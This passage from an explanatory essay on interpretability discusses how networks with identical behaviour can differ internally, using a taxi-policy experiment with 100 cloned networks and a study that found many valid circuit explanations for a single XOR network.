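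When the numbers were in their usual order, none of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of its variation at one frequency. When they were ordered by their logarithms, 496 neurons did, and four frequencies dominated the embeddings. The same method appeared in about 80% of random starts. Nguyen calls it a Clock but doesn't report either of Zhong and colleagues' measures, so it could equally be a Pizza that works on logarithms.

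### A hundred cloned taxi drivers

Clocks and Pizzas give the same answers but different scores. Gross and colleagues looked for policies that behaved identically but had different internals. In their simulated task, a taxi must complete five passenger trips without running out of fuel. They found an optimal policy using the model checker Storm, a program that calculates exact probabilities for random systems. They then trained 100 networks to imitate that policy, all on the same data but with different random initial weights.

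To compare the networks' behaviour, they built each one's *induced Markov chain*:

1. Start in the first state and get the network's action.
2. Record every state that could follow, with its probability.
3. Repeat this for each new state until there are none left.

Two networks with the same chain have the same chance of producing any sequence of states. Matching chains are therefore stronger evidence than a sample of matching runs, which can miss a rare difference. The chain records where the taxi can go but not which action took it there, so it would not distinguish two actions with identical effects.

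Grouping the 100 networks by identical chains gave ten groups. The largest contained 82 networks, all certain to complete the five trips. The other 18 networks failed at least some of the time.

Gross and colleagues compared the internals of the 82 networks by ranking the ten inputs by *saliency*, which measures how much a small change in an input affects the network's output. Some networks ranked fuel second and the taxi's horizontal position third, and others the reverse. These differences look modest, because the top four inputs were always the same in the rankings they printed, which cover 21 networks.

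Saliency is also a rough guide to mechanism, because a network can be very sensitive to an input that never changes in practice. The top input in all these rankings was a flag for whether the task is over, which presumably never changes while the taxi still has decisions to make.

They then took five networks with identical chains but different rankings and required more trips. The table shows the percentage chance of completing all the trips.

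| Policy | 5 trips | 6 trips | 7 trips | 8 trips | 9 or 10 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 100 | 100 | 100 | 23 | 0 |
| Third | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 100 | 88 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Fifth | 100 | 100 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice among the five networks' actions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

No test on the original task could have predicted these differences, because the networks behaved identically there. Majority voting helped up to seven trips but failed at eight, where the second network alone sometimes succeeded. The last row shows that in every state that mattered, at least one of the five networks still proposed a good action. But Storm had to compute which action to take, so the networks could not have achieved this result on their own.

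Gross and colleagues conclude that the internal differences affect behavior when conditions change. That must be true in a broad sense, since networks with the same weights would have kept behaving alike. But the saliency rankings may not capture the differences that matter. The number of completed trips is one of the inputs, and the longer tasks push it beyond its range in training, where networks can easily diverge. A useful control would run the same test on networks with identical rankings. If they diverged just as much, the rankings would be of little use for predicting failures.

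### How many explanations fit one network?

Internal evidence can be as ambiguous as behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations of a single network pass the standard tests. Their first network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search it exhaustively.

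They tried two common strategies. One starts by looking for a *circuit*, a part of the network that gives the right output without the rest. They found 85 that did so perfectly. They then found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit to read its neurons as logic gates consistently from layer to layer.

A single neuron shows how this can happen. Suppose its activity is the sum of the two binary inputs, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. If anything above 0.5 counts as "on", the neuron is an OR gate, and if the threshold is 1.5, it is an AND gate. Later neurons must fit the same interpretation, which rules out some combinations, but many remain.

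The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. For XOR, the algorithm could be "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". To test for it, researchers copy the activity of some neurons from a run on one input into a run on another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This is stricter than translating one system's states into another's, as Mikulik and colleagues did with their bandit players, because it tests each intermediate step separately. Even so, both candidate algorithms that Méloux and colleagues tried passed perfectly, with 159 different assignments of their steps to neurons.

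These totals overstate how many fundamentally different explanations there are. The count treats the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, and some of the 85 circuits probably contain others. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so it offers few chances to catch a wrong explanation. But overcounting doesn't explain why two incompatible algorithms both passed a causal test.

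As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one assignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

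One response that Méloux and colleagues discuss is to accept many explanations, as long as each helps predict or control the network. In an earlier dispute, Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions may work by activating pathways the network doesn't normally use. Wu and colleagues replied in part that such explanations can still predict and control the network's behaviour. Usefulness is a reasonable standard for someone who wants to edit a network, but meeting it doesn't establish which algorithm the network normally runs.

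Another response is to prefer the simplest explanation. In these experiments, that criterion still left more than one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different algorithm. Stricter causal tests would require an explanation to account for the whole network, including why the parts it leaves out don't matter. Such tests should eliminate many small circuits that work in isolation but don't drive the full network's output.

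They also point to a proposal by Vilas and colleagues that an explanation should have to pass several different kinds of test. Zhong and colleagues did this for the Pizza. They checked the formula against the network's scores, compared its gradients, and predicted which sums would fail after they removed circles. A wrong explanation is less likely to pass all three tests by luck than to pass just one. However, the tests only help to choose between explanations that someone has thought of. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say that nobody had previously identified the torus, so earlier comparisons between the Clock and the Pizza could not have found it.
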